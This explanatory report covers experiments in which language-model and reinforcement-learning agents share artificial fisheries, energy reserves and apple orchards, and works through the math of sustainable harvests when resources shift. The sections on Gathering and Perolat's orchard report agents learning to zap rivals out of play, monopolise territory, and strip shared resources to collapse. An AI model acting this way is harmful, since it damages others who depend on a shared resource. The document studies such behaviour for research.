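# Common-pool resource experiments with AI agents when resource levels shift

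## What is a common-pool resource experiment, and what can shift in one?

A common-pool resource is a shared resource that is hard to keep anyone from using, and each unit that one user takes is gone for the others. Fish stocks, groundwater and grazing land are the standard examples. In a common-pool resource experiment, researchers give a small group an artificial version, such as a lake described in text or an orchard in a simple video game, and record how much each member takes and how long the supply lasts. Economists have run such experiments with people for decades. The idea of putting AI agents in the same position goes back to at least 1993, when, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts, Turner argued that artificial agents drawing on a limited resource could reproduce the problem people face in sharing one.

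In the simplest experiments, the resource follows the same rule in every round. Real resources are less consistent, and researchers have begun to change the artificial ones too, by removing part of the stock, slowing its growth, or restoring a failed supply. These changes raise the questions of whether the agents adjust what they take and whether an observer could tell a sensible adjustment from overuse.

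In these experiments, the stock is the amount of the resource present at a given time. The harvest is the amount that one agent, or the whole group, takes in a round. Regrowth is how much the remaining stock increases before the next round, and the carrying capacity is the largest stock the environment can hold. Because regrowth depends on how much the users leave, a large harvest in one round can lead to a small one in the next.

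When a user takes a unit of a shared resource, most of the resulting loss falls on other users. Suppose five fishers share a half-empty lake in which whatever they leave doubles by next month. If one fisher leaves an extra ton in the water and the five then split the resulting two tons evenly, that fisher gets back only two-fifths of a ton. Restraint therefore benefits the group but leaves the fisher worse off. Economic theory predicts that users will keep taking as long as the gain from one more unit exceeds their own share of the damage (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). When Perolat and colleagues put a single artificial agent alone in their apple orchard, it learned to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty came from sharing.

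The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in a 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons". He pictured a pasture open to all, where each herder collects the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. He doubted that appeals to conscience could prevent this, since people who ignore them gain an advantage over those who comply. He concluded that users need binding limits.

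Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Nobel laureate in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found many groups that had sustained them for long periods under rules they made themselves. In her laboratory experiments with Roy Gardner and James Walker, people who could not talk to one another overused the resource even more than game theory predicted. Face-to-face talk reduced the overuse, and groups that chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the best possible return. Ostrom thought a group's success depended on, among other things, how well its rules fit the local resource. Rules that work when a resource is plentiful may work badly once it is depleted.

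Users may also show more restraint in theory than Hardin's pasture example suggests. When the same users meet repeatedly, even selfish ones may hold back, provided they care enough about later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that in their game, where four electricity users share an energy reserve, selfish users who valued each round at 95% of the previous one would have kept the reserve going.

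### One round, step by step

GovSim, a widely used simulation for language-model agents, follows the usual sequence. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and then makes them public, and the agents can then discuss what happened and what to do next. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below five tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run that avoids collapse lasts 12 months.

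With five agents and a full lake, a catch of 10 tons each leaves 50 tons, which double back to 100. A catch of 12 tons each leaves 40, so the next month opens with 80. If the agents then take another 12 tons each, only 20 remain, and the lake recovers to just 40. An agent can therefore go from slightly overfishing to ruining the lake in two months without changing its catch. Catching too little is also wasteful, because once enough fish remain to refill the lake, leaving more adds nothing to the next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues therefore measure efficiency as well as survival.

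Experiments differ a good deal in what agents can see. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a GovSim-style fishery in which each agent receives the current stock and carrying capacity, a label for the trend (growing, stable or declining), the other agents' previous harvests and any messages. Warnings appear when the stock runs low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their electricity users no way to communicate or to observe one another's past withdrawals. The fishery agents have much more information for noticing a decline than the electricity users do, so a failure to adjust can't be interpreted the same way in both experiments.

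In the apple-orchard games, agents collect apples as they move around a map, rather than in a separate harvesting phase. They see only the part of the map near them. New apples appear at a rate that depends on how many are still growing nearby, and if agents strip an area bare, nothing grows back there until the game resets. The best-known current version is Commons Harvest, one of the games in the Melting Pot test suite.

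### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, agents begin by moving at random. Each agent estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and corrects its estimates based on what happens next. No one tells the agents that apples are scarce or that the other agents matter, so anything they do about either is learned over thousands of steps of play.

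In a language-model agent, software describes the situation in words, a large language model writes a response, and the software converts the response into an action. Many of these agents also have a written memory of earlier rounds and a separate planning step. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reproduces one agent's reasoning in the fishery. The agent noted that all five fishers were competing for the same fish, looked for the best sustainable catch, and asked for ten tons. The other four also asked for ten tons, though no one had proposed that amount.

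Reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents face a change in the resource with different preparation. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, tested both in Commons Harvest. Their reinforcement-learning agents had trained for 1.28 million steps, earning one point per apple. The training included no sudden losses, but the agents had encountered low apple counts and might have learned from them. The language-model agents, which ran on GPT-4, had no practice in the game and relied on general knowledge. They also moved in turns, while the trained agents moved simultaneously. Differences between the two groups therefore reflect the set-up as well as the type of agent.

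Instructions also complicate experiments with language-model agents. Piatti and colleagues worded theirs to avoid nudging the agents towards cooperation or greed, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to keep its own electricity running. Agents that harvest heavily under the second instruction are partly doing what they were told.

### What can shift

A resource shift is a change in stock, regrowth or carrying capacity that the agents' own harvests did not cause. The simplest is a one-off loss of stock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues programmed a simulated orchard to delete each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 at set moments, always leaving at least one on every tree. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) applies one to three such losses to groups of people as well as to language-model agents. This kind of loss does not change the growth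 rule, so the stock can recover if the agents hold off harvesting for a while.

When regrowth slows, the same remaining stock produces less every round, so waiting for it to recover takes longer. A harvest that was safe at the old rate can now run the stock down, even though nothing visible has happened to it. Faster regrowth allows a larger harvest. In the energy game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the regeneration rate is the only feature of the environment that differs between the main conditions.

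The carrying capacity can also change. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a fishery in which the capacity either stays at 100 units or declines during the run to 65 or to 56. The remaining fish still double, but only up to the current capacity. Agents that had already fished the stock well below the new capacity would feel no immediate effect, because their stock would not have reached the limit anyway. An increase is just as easy to miss, because it does nothing for a group that never leaves enough fish to reach the old capacity.

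Random regrowth poses a different problem because supply varies while the underlying rule stays the same. In Commons Harvest, each missing apple regrows with some probability at each step, so a tree can yield few apples for a while by chance. An agent that cuts back every time this happens will waste apples, but one that never responds will be slow to notice a real decline. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that, in laboratory studies with people, uncertainty about the level of a resource increased over-extraction. Their own energy reserve has no random changes, so that uncertainty cannot explain any overuse they saw.

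Finally, a resource can recover before anyone reports it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 language-model agents one computing job each and a choice of two servers. One server could process two jobs per round throughout. The other was down for the first two rounds and then came back with room for six, but the shared status report ran two rounds late and listed its capacity as zero until the deadline. To use the recovered server, some agent had to try it despite the report. Crowding a server wastes requests in that round but, unlike overfishing a lake, does not shrink the next round's capacity, so a wrong guess does less harm.

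### Decline that the agents cause

A stock can also collapse without any outside change if the agents themselves change. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the growth rule stayed the same throughout training, but after about 900 episodes the agents had become so quick at collecting apples that the orchard was bare roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

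On a graph of the stock, this can look much like a drought. Falling capacity doesn't prove an outside cause either. In the energy game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents can reduce the reserve's capacity themselves, because draining it too deeply or cycling too much energy through it wears it out, as with a battery.

Outsiders who overharvest fall between the two categories. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran a separate set of tests in which two bots entered the orchard, harvested unsustainably for a while and left. Other users caused that loss rather than the original agents, so a sensible response might include dealing with those users. A decline can also have both causes, one after the other. After a sudden loss of apples, regrowth slows because fewer apples remain, and agents that keep harvesting at their old pace will deplete the rest. The initial loss is a resource shift,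 but the agents cause the further decline.

### Changes within a run and differences between runs

Some experimenters change the resource while the agents are using it. Others fix the conditions at the start of each run and compare runs. Rehm's declining fishery, the apple losses and the server recovery are of the first type. The energy game is of the second type. Each group has the same regeneration rate throughout, and the experiment compares groups in abundance with groups in scarcity.

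Comparing runs with different fixed growth rates can show whether agents take less where the resource grows more slowly. It cannot show whether agents notice a change in the growth rate and adjust, because the rate stays the same throughout each run. A group might choose a suitable harvest from its opening instructions and never revise it. That group would do well in every fixed condition but badly the first time the growth rate changed during a run. Only a change within a run directly tests whether agents adapt.

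The weakness of within-run designs is that other things also change during a run. Agents build up a history with one another, the stock moves in response to their harvests, and the final round gets closer. A drop in harvest after round six could come from any of these, so researchers need matching runs without the resource shift. Rehm includes a fishery with constant capacity, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compare each disturbed orchard with an undisturbed one.

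### The four cases

When harvests rise or fall after a shift, an observer needs a benchmark to judge them. A common one is the sustainable harvest, the most a group can take in a round without leaving the next round's stock lower than this one's. This standard is lenient for a depleted lake, since a group can meet it indefinitely while the lake stays depleted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead measure how far the reserve has fallen below the level at which it replenishes fastest. The same harvest can pass one test and fail the other, so a finding of overuse is hard to interpret unless its benchmark is stated.

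A prudent cut reduces the harvest to a level the changed resource can sustain. For example, if disease kills half the fish, the agents reduce their catch enough for the stock to hold steady or rebuild.

Agents can cut their catch and still overfish if the sustainable harvest has fallen further than the catch. This may happen when their restraint is real but too small, as when they trim their catch slightly after the lake loses nearly half its capacity. Catches also fall near the end of any collapse because few fish are left, so the monthly totals may keep falling even while agents take almost everything in the water.

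An increase in use is prudent when it follows a real improvement in the resource, such as a rebuilt stock or faster growth, and doesn't push the stock back down. For example, sending jobs to the recovered server in Ezaki and colleagues' study is prudent up to the number it can process. Treating every rise in use as greed would wrongly count this as a fault.

A larger harvest is overuse when it exceeds what the resource can now replace. This can happen without any recovery, as when agents rush to take what they can from a shrinking stock. It can also happen during a recovery, when agents see more fish and raise their catches by more than the recovery allows, causing the stock to decline again.

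## How much should a group harvest when the stock, its growth or its limit changes?

The answer depends on how the resource grows back and on what the group wants from it. The fisheries and the energy reserve in these experiments use one of two growth rules, and both are simple enough that the right harvest can be worked out by hand. (The apple orchards use a local, random rule with no such neat formula.)

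### Growth by multiplication, up to a cap

GovSim's rule is easy to write as a formula. If S is the stock at the start of a round, H the group's total harvest, g the growth factor (the number that multiplies whatever is left) and K the carrying capacity, then next round's stock S' is

S' = min(K, g(S − H)).

In the lake of Piatti and colleagues, g is 2 and K is 100. In Rehm's declining fisheries, K falls during the run.

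As long as the stock S is within the capacity, a harvest H is sustainable if g(S − H) ≥ S, where g is the growth factor. This rearranges to H ≤ S(1 − 1/g), so if the stock left after the harvest doubles (g = 2), the group can take up to half of S.

Five agents at a full lake of 100 tons can take 10 tons each per month. If disease kills 40 tons of fish, 60 remain and the limit falls to 30, or 6 each. Agents who cut their catch by a fifth, from 10 tons each to 8, still take 40 together. The remaining 20 tons double to 40, and the agents empty the lake the next month by taking 8 each again. Without the cut, they would have taken 50 tons and then the last 20, also emptying the lake in the second month.

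If growth speeds up instead, so that the stock left after each harvest triples, the limit rises to two-thirds of the stock. With a full lake, the agents can raise their harvest from 10 tons each to 13. That takes 65 tons and leaves 35, which is enough to refill the lake. If the growth factor falls to 1.5, the limit drops to a third of the stock, or about 33 tons from a full lake. Agents who keep taking 10 tons each will have 75 tons in the lake the next month and 37.5 the month after, which is no longer enough for 10 each.

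When the capacity falls to 65 tons, the limit for a full lake is 32.5 tons. Piatti and colleagues allow only whole tons, so under their rules the group could take 32, and five members taking equal shares could each take six.

The same change in harvest can therefore sustain one lake and ruin another. At a stock of 60 tons, a cut from ten tons to eight exactly sustains a lake whose stock triples but ruins one whose stock doubles. A larger catch can even be the right response to a decline. If the agents know that a full lake's capacity will drop from 100 tons to 65 by next month, they need to leave only 32.5 tons to fill the smaller lake, so they can take 67.5 now and lose nothing later. An observer would see the catch rise by a third as the lake shrank, and would probably mistake this for a rush to catch the last fish.

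### Holding a stock and rebuilding it

After the loss to 60 tons, a group that takes the sustainable 30 every month stays at 60, whereas a group that takes only 10, or two tons each, leaves 50 and has a full lake the next month. In general, refilling the lake in one round means leaving K/g, so the most the group can take is S − K/g. (If that number is negative, even a month without fishing won't fill the lake.)

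| Situation | Most the group can take and hold the stock | Most it can take and have a full lake next month |
|---|---|---|
| Full lake: stock 100, growth factor 2, capacity 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Stock falls to 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Growth factor rises to 3, stock 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Growth factor falls to 1.5, stock 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Capacity and stock fall to 65 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Stock falls to 60 while the growth factor is 3 | 40 | 26.7 |

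After only two months, the group that rebuilt its stock has caught as much as the group that held its stock steady, 60 tons each. From then on it catches 20 tons a month more, which brings its 12-month total to 560 tons, compared with 360 for the other group. Piatti and colleagues measure efficiency against 50 tons a month, so the group that only held its stock would score 60% despite a perfect survival record.

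But two tons each may be too little to live on. In Rehm's fishery, each agent needs seven units a round, so five agents need 35. They can cover a shortfall from savings, but an agent that runs out leaves the game for good. The lake sustains a harvest of only 32.5 at a capacity of 65, and 28 at a capacity of 56. At either capacity, no harvest can both feed all five agents and keep the stock steady, so the group has to live on what it saved when the lake was fuller or support fewer members.

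### Logistic growth and the maximum sustainable yield

Under logistic growth, a stock of X left after the harvest grows by rX(1 − X/K), where r is the growth rate of a very small stock and K is the carrying capacity. Growth is slow in a nearly empty lake because there are few fish to breed, and slow in a nearly full one because of crowding. Growth is proportional to X(K − X), and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so growth peaks when X is half of K. Growth at that point is rK/4, the maximum sustainable yield.

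With a carrying capacity (K) of 100 tons and a growth rate (r) of 1, leaving 50 tons of fish in the water produces 25 more, while leaving either 20 or 80 produces 16. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use this growth rule in a fishery for language-model agents and score the group's catch as a fraction of the largest sustainable catch.

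They treat a score above 1 as overharvesting that leads to collapse. Repeated scores above 1 do lead to collapse, but a single one can be harmless. A group with a full lake of 100 tons can take 50 in the first round, for a score of 2, leave 50, and collect 25 every round after that. The sustainable harvest is also too strict for a nearly full lake. A group that starts with 96 tons can take only 16 if it wants 96 again next round, but if it let the stock fall to 75, it could take 25 every round.

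Their agents also choose how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch is proportional to effort times stock. If the stock drops by 40% and no agent changes its effort, the catch also drops by 40%.

Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016) point out in *Harvesting the Commons* that the maximum sustainable yield is proportional to both the growth rate r and the carrying capacity K. If r halves, the yield halves, but the stock to leave is still K/2. If K halves, both the yield and the stock to leave halve.

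A group that takes the same amount every round can go a long time without trouble and then fail abruptly. Suppose it takes 20 tons a round from a lake with K = 100 and r = 1. If a loss cuts the stock from 50 tons to 40, the group can keep taking 20, because 40 tons grow by 24. But below about 28 tons, the stock grows by less than the harvest and shrinks every round until it is gone. At 25 tons, for example, it grows by less than 19. If r falls below 0.8, no stock of any size can support a harvest of 20.

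Dasgupta and colleagues' model has a similar threshold. The users are so numerous that none has a noticeable effect on the resource, and each harvests until one more unit is no longer worth the effort. If the total they want is below the maximum sustainable yield, the resource lasts without any management, and the users harvest at the rate that is best for the group. A drought or an outbreak of disease can push that yield below the total, and the users then ruin the resource even though they want no more than before.

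### What a planner would do

Economists often judge a group against an imaginary planner who sets everyone's harvest to maximise the group's total payoff over time. The planner weights a payoff one round later by a discount factor. With monthly rounds and a factor of 0.95, a ton of fish next month counts as much as 0.95 tons today.

In the doubling lake, a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month, which are worth 1.9 tons today, so the planner leaves it. Once 50 tons remain, leaving more adds nothing to next month's stock, because 50 tons already double to the lake's cap of 100. The planner therefore takes only what exceeds 50 tons, which is 50 tons from a full lake, 10 from a lake of 60, and nothing from a lake of 40. Fisheries economists call this rule constant escapement, after the fish that escape the harvest.

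Logistic growth tapers off gradually, so the planner stops a little sooner. In Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, the planner of a lake with K = 100 and r = 1 leaves 47.5 tons when future catches are discounted at 5% a year (a discount factor of about 0.95). Each extra ton left in the water adds r(1 − 2X/K) tons of growth, and the planner leaves fish until that return falls to the discount rate i. Solving for X gives

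X = (K/2)(1 − i/r).

With no discounting, the planner leaves a stock of K/2, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. The planner leaves less as the discount rate rises, and nothing once it reaches the growth rate r. Running the resource down to zero is then the best policy for the whole group, even if nobody is selfish or miscalculates. This is especially likely with slow-growing species, because even a patient planner's discount rate may exceed their growth rate.

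The formula also has the awkward implication that the planner should leave fewer fish when growth slows, because the fish have become a worse investment. If r falls from 1 to 0.2 in Sethi and colleagues' lake, the stock to leave drops from 47.5 tons to 37.5. The planner had been catching about 25 tons a year. In the first year of slow growth the catch is 15 tons, which is overuse when judged by the sustainable harvest, since the stock has grown by only 5. After that, the annual catch settles at a little under 5 tons.

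Because fish in the GovSim lake can double in a month, emptying it makes sense only if a ton caught next month is worth less than half a ton caught now. If a stock grows by only 4% a round and the discount factor is 0.95, a ton left behind is worth just 0.99 tons caught now, so harvesting it now is slightly better. In a final round known in advance, a planner who cares only about total catch would take everything, regardless of the growth rate.

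The best harvest can also depend on how much stock remains. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied resources whose benefits are not proportional to the harvest. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the resource's growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the stock starts out small. A sudden loss of stock could therefore change the best plan from conservation to depletion, even if the growth potential and the interest rate stayed the same.

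### What self-interested users would do

Real groups seldom have a planner. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled two users who share a fish stock and each act in their own interest. Each user chooses its catch based on the current stock, not on the other's past actions, and takes the other's catch into account. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own policy alone.

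*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) gives the solution for two identical users. A remaining stock of s, measured as a fraction of the carrying capacity, grows to s^α by the next round, where α lies between 0 and 1 and a lower α means faster regrowth. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so a catch near zero lowers the payoff drastically. With a discount factor of δ, a planner would have each user take (1 − δα)/2 of the stock, but in equilibrium each takes (1 − δα)/(2 − δα).

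With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.5, each harvester takes 26% of the stock under the planner and 34% in equilibrium. The rivals' stock eventually settles at 31% of capacity, compared with 48% under the planner. They then catch about 14% less than under the planner, even though they take a larger share of the stock.

A smaller harvest after a shock does not show that a group is cooperating, because rivals like these also cut back when conditions get worse. Both the planner and the rivals take a fixed share of the stock, so if disease kills 40% of the fish, both cut their catches by 40%. If regrowth slows and α rises to 0.8, the rivals reduce their combined share from 69% to 39%, but the planner's share is now 24%, so the rivals still take about 60% more than that benchmark.

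Planners can also disagree. Sethi and colleagues' planner counts every ton equally, so it would give up a year's catch for more fish later. If their fishery had settled at its usual stock of about 72 tons and then lost 40% of it, this planner would close the fishery until the stock recovered. Amir and Nannerup's planner treats a catch of zero as a disaster, so it would cut the catch by 40% and keep fishing. The better guide depends on whether the users can survive a bad round.

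In some cases, the best response to a change in growth is to keep harvesting the same share of the stock. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that multiplies by a fixed factor each round with no upper limit, and the share each user takes then doesn't depend on that factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, a planner always leaves 95% of the stock and rivals leave about 90%. When the stock grows by 12% a round, it increases under both the planner and the rivals. When growth slows to 8%, the stock still increases under the planner but dwindles to nothing under the rivals, who still take the same share. Below about 5%, it shrinks under the planner too.

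Amir and Nannerup found two ways to prevent the overuse. In the first, the users commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches. Each can then leave fish without the other responding by taking more, and the result matches the planner's. But a schedule drawn up for the old lake doesn't help when the lake changes unexpectedly, and Amir and Nannerup note that such commitments lose many of their useful properties once growth is uncertain. In the second, each user holds back as long as the other does, and both return to heavy fishing if either cheats. This threat can support restraint, and in some cases the planner's outcome, but only if users can see past catches.

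Patience matters for self-interested users as well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that, under scarcity, selfish users would sustain the energy reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 but deplete it at 0.90.

### When the future is uncertain

Economics only partly supports the idea that a careful group should take less when it doesn't know what the resource will do next. *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models* (Reed, 1979) showed that constant escapement remains the best policy when growth varies at random, provided the manager knows the current stock before setting the catch. Under this policy, the manager aims to leave the same amount of stock after each harvest, and so takes less after a bad year because there is less above that target. Sethi and colleagues found that even growth swings of 50% in either direction barely changed how much to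 leave.

Uncertainty about the current stock matters much more. With measurement errors of up to 50%, the best policy in Sethi and colleagues' model opens the fishery at a measured stock of about 30 tons, although a manager with perfect information would keep it closed below 47.5 tons. If the measured stock is 45 tons, the true stock might be well above the target, and catching nothing would then be wasteful. At high readings, the policy is more cautious and leaves more fish than it would under certainty, because the true stock may be smaller than measured.

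When growth, measurement and the enforcement of quotas were all highly uncertain, the best fixed target was to leave 69 tons, and it still carried a 57% chance of extinction within 50 years. The flexible policy cut that risk to roughly zero and earned 42% more. GovSim agents see the exact stock, so their situation is closer to that of Reed's manager. The orchard agents see only nearby apples, so they face something more like uncertain measurement.

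The threat of a sudden collapse can be a reason to harvest either more or less. If the group can't influence the risk, a chance of losing the whole stock favors harvesting sooner, just as extra impatience would. For fish that double every month, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 would take everything at once only if the risk reached about 47% a month. For a stock that grows by 10% a round, a risk of 5% a round is enough for the same planner to do so.

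If heavier use makes a collapse more likely, the group has a reason to leave more fish, but also a reason to take them before they disappear. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener note in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts* that earlier work on this case could not settle which effect is stronger. When heavy use instead raises the chance of a change in how the system grows, and the stock itself survives, they found that the best policy is to keep a larger stock.

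In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, Walker, Weikard and Richter added a risk of permanent collapse to Levhari and Mirman's fishery model, with the risk growing as users left fewer fish. When the stock grew slowly and users discounted the future heavily, the best policy was to fish it to extinction rather than let it recover. Walker and colleagues call this "pre-emptive depletion". It was optimal even for some groups that cooperated fully, and it was optimal under a wider range of conditions when one user broke away.

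## How do trained agents in commons-harvest games respond as apples run low?

Agents in commons-harvest games receive no figures for how many apples remain or how fast they grow back, so they have to learn from experience that a nearly bare patch needs different treatment from a full one. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules of Commons Harvest, the version that DeepMind researchers built for the Melting Pot suite.

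### The rules of Commons Harvest

In the standard map, seven agents share an open field with six patches of apples. Each agent sees nine rows of squares ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. At each step it can move, turn or fire a beam that temporarily removes any rival it hits. Agents earn points only by walking onto apples, which are worth one point each.

A picked apple can grow back in the same place, and the probability depends on how many apples remain within two squares. This rule comes from experiments with people. Perolat and colleagues adapted it for artificial agents, with higher regrowth probabilities than Melting Pot now uses.

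| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step, Perolat and colleagues | Chance of regrowth per step, Commons Harvest | Average wait in Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 | 40 steps |

An emptied patch stays bare until the game resets, but most of its regrowth is lost before the last apple is picked. Suppose a patch has five places for apples, arranged in a cross so that each is within two squares of all the others. Agents that always leave three apples can pick about another 50 apples over 1,000 steps. If they leave only two, they get about 15, and if they leave one, about four. For this reason, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) counts taking an apple with few neighbours as antisocial.

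Sharing the same patch makes restraint harder. Perolat and colleagues and Agapiou and colleagues both trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away was worth 37% of an immediate one. At that rate, taking one of the patch's three apples loses later growth worth about 3.5 apples, so a lone agent should leave it. If seven agents split the growth evenly, the one that takes the apple bears only a seventh of the loss, about half an apple, and gains overall. A rival may also take any apple it leaves.

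### Reacting and learning

A trained agent follows a policy, which links what the agent sees to what it does. Even under a fixed policy, the agent may behave differently when few apples are in view, for example by walking away from a patch that is down to three. Learning changes the policy, usually over hundreds or thousands of episodes. Both are responses to scarcity, but learning is too slow to help when apples suddenly run short during an episode.

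Agents in these games also have an advantage over real resource users, because the orchard is restored at the start of every episode. They can ruin it hundreds of times while learning a better policy.

An agent's memory limits what it can react to. Perolat and colleagues' agents chose each action from the current image alone. They could learn to treat a sparse patch differently from a dense one, but they could not tell whether a sparse patch was recovering or declining. The agents in the Melting Pot experiments had a memory component, so they could at least potentially notice a trend.

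### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) described an early experiment that linked scarcity to conflict. It introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for games played over many steps in which policies that benefit the individual leave the group worse off. In one of its games, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to remove the other agent for a set time, which takes two hits.

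Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting and counted how often they fired. Agents fired more when apples returned slowly or a hit removed a rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, one agent couldn't collect them all, so removing the other brought no benefit.

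Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive in general. In Gathering, the reward for removing a rival comes later, when the agent has the apples to itself, whereas patience in a fishery usually favors restraint. Agents with larger neural networks also fired at rivals more often, probably because aiming at a moving target is harder to learn than picking apples.

The researchers compared what agents learned when trained at different fixed levels of apple scarcity. They did not test how agents trained with plentiful apples respond when apples become scarce. The agents also could not overuse the resource, because apples in Gathering return after a fixed delay however many the agents pick. The results therefore show that scarcity can teach agents to fight over a supply, but not that it can teach them to destroy it.

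### From skill to collapse to conflict

In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, heavy picking could destroy the supply. Twelve agents learned independently, each trying to raise its own score. The researchers followed four measures, because an individual agent's score says little about the state of the group. If agent i collects Rᵢ apples in an episode of T steps, and there are N agents, then

efficiency = ΣRᵢ / T

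equality = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2NΣRᵢ).

Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Equality is 1 when every agent collects the same number and falls towards 0 as one agent takes everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that pick steadily throughout score about 500, while agents that pick steadily but empty the orchard by the halfway point score about 250. Peace is the average number of agents in play, excluding those sitting out after a hit.

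The sustainability measure works well while the growth rule stays the same, but it would be misleading after a resource shift. If regrowth slowed halfway through an episode, even a group that cut back perfectly would collect fewer apples later, and its score would fall.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", agents moved at random at first, then gradually learned to head for denser patches. They found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it. Apples remained plentiful because the agents could not yet pick them faster than they regrew.

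In the second phase, "tragedy", the orchard began to collapse after about 900 episodes because the agents had learned to pick apples too quickly for it to recover. Each agent gained by reaching apples first, while the other eleven bore most of the loss from reduced regrowth. As the agents got better at picking, the group therefore became worse off, even though no agent's goal had become greedier.

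The recovery began at around episode 1,500, in a phase the researchers call "maturity". When apples were very scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival stopped it from taking an apple they could take themselves. They later did this when apples were more plentiful too. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so frequent firing left fewer agents picking at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling.

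When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam that agents used to remove rivals, the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended. This supports the explanation that removing rivals, rather than further practice at picking, saved most of the apples by leaving fewer agents in the orchard. An observer who saw only the number of apples and the total harvest might conclude instead that the agents had learned restraint.

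An agent did show something closer to restraint when it could keep others out of an area. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It learned to guard a small territory, kept the apples there in good supply, and collected more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. The guard was in much the same position as an agent playing alone, since it would collect most of what it left to grow.

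Some agents gained more than others. On maps with walled regions, inequality was greater when a region had a single entrance, because an agent that learned early to guard it could keep the others out. The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, whatever the others did, an agent did better by using the beam, so all twelve had an incentive to use it. The group would have collected the most if five agents had used the beam and seven had never fired.

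All of this evidence concerns learning over many episodes. The first use of the beam under extreme scarcity suggests that agents also reacted to how many apples they could see, but the four measures summarize whole episodes, so they cannot show how an agent's behavior changed as a patch emptied.

### How selfish can restrained agents be?

Conflict can reduce the pressure on an orchard, and so can giving agents a stake in one another's harvests. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how large that stake has to be in Commons Harvest.

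Agents were first trained on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept good results. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples and nothing could regrow. Adding agents leaves fewer apples for each, which is a kind of scarcity, but it also reduces each agent's share of the damage it causes. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

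Willis and colleagues then had the agents exchange rewards. Each agent kept a fraction s of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i's new reward was

Rᵢ' = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1, agents are fully selfish. With seven agents, s = 1/7 makes each agent value everyone's apples equally. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still does better by cooperating. The lower this level, the more sharing is needed to make cooperation worthwhile for every agent.

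In Commons Harvest, the change from failure to success was estimated to occur when agents kept between 29% and 33% of their own rewards. The group collected an average of 295 apples per episode when agents kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. This change was quite abrupt, since another agent's apple was worth a third as much to an agent as its own at 33%, and about 40% as much at 29%.

The estimate is for agents that start out selfish. Agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues note that longer training or more runs might change the range. Even the cooperative groups collected fewer apples than a single agent on the same map, apparently because seven independent learners had trouble coordinating.

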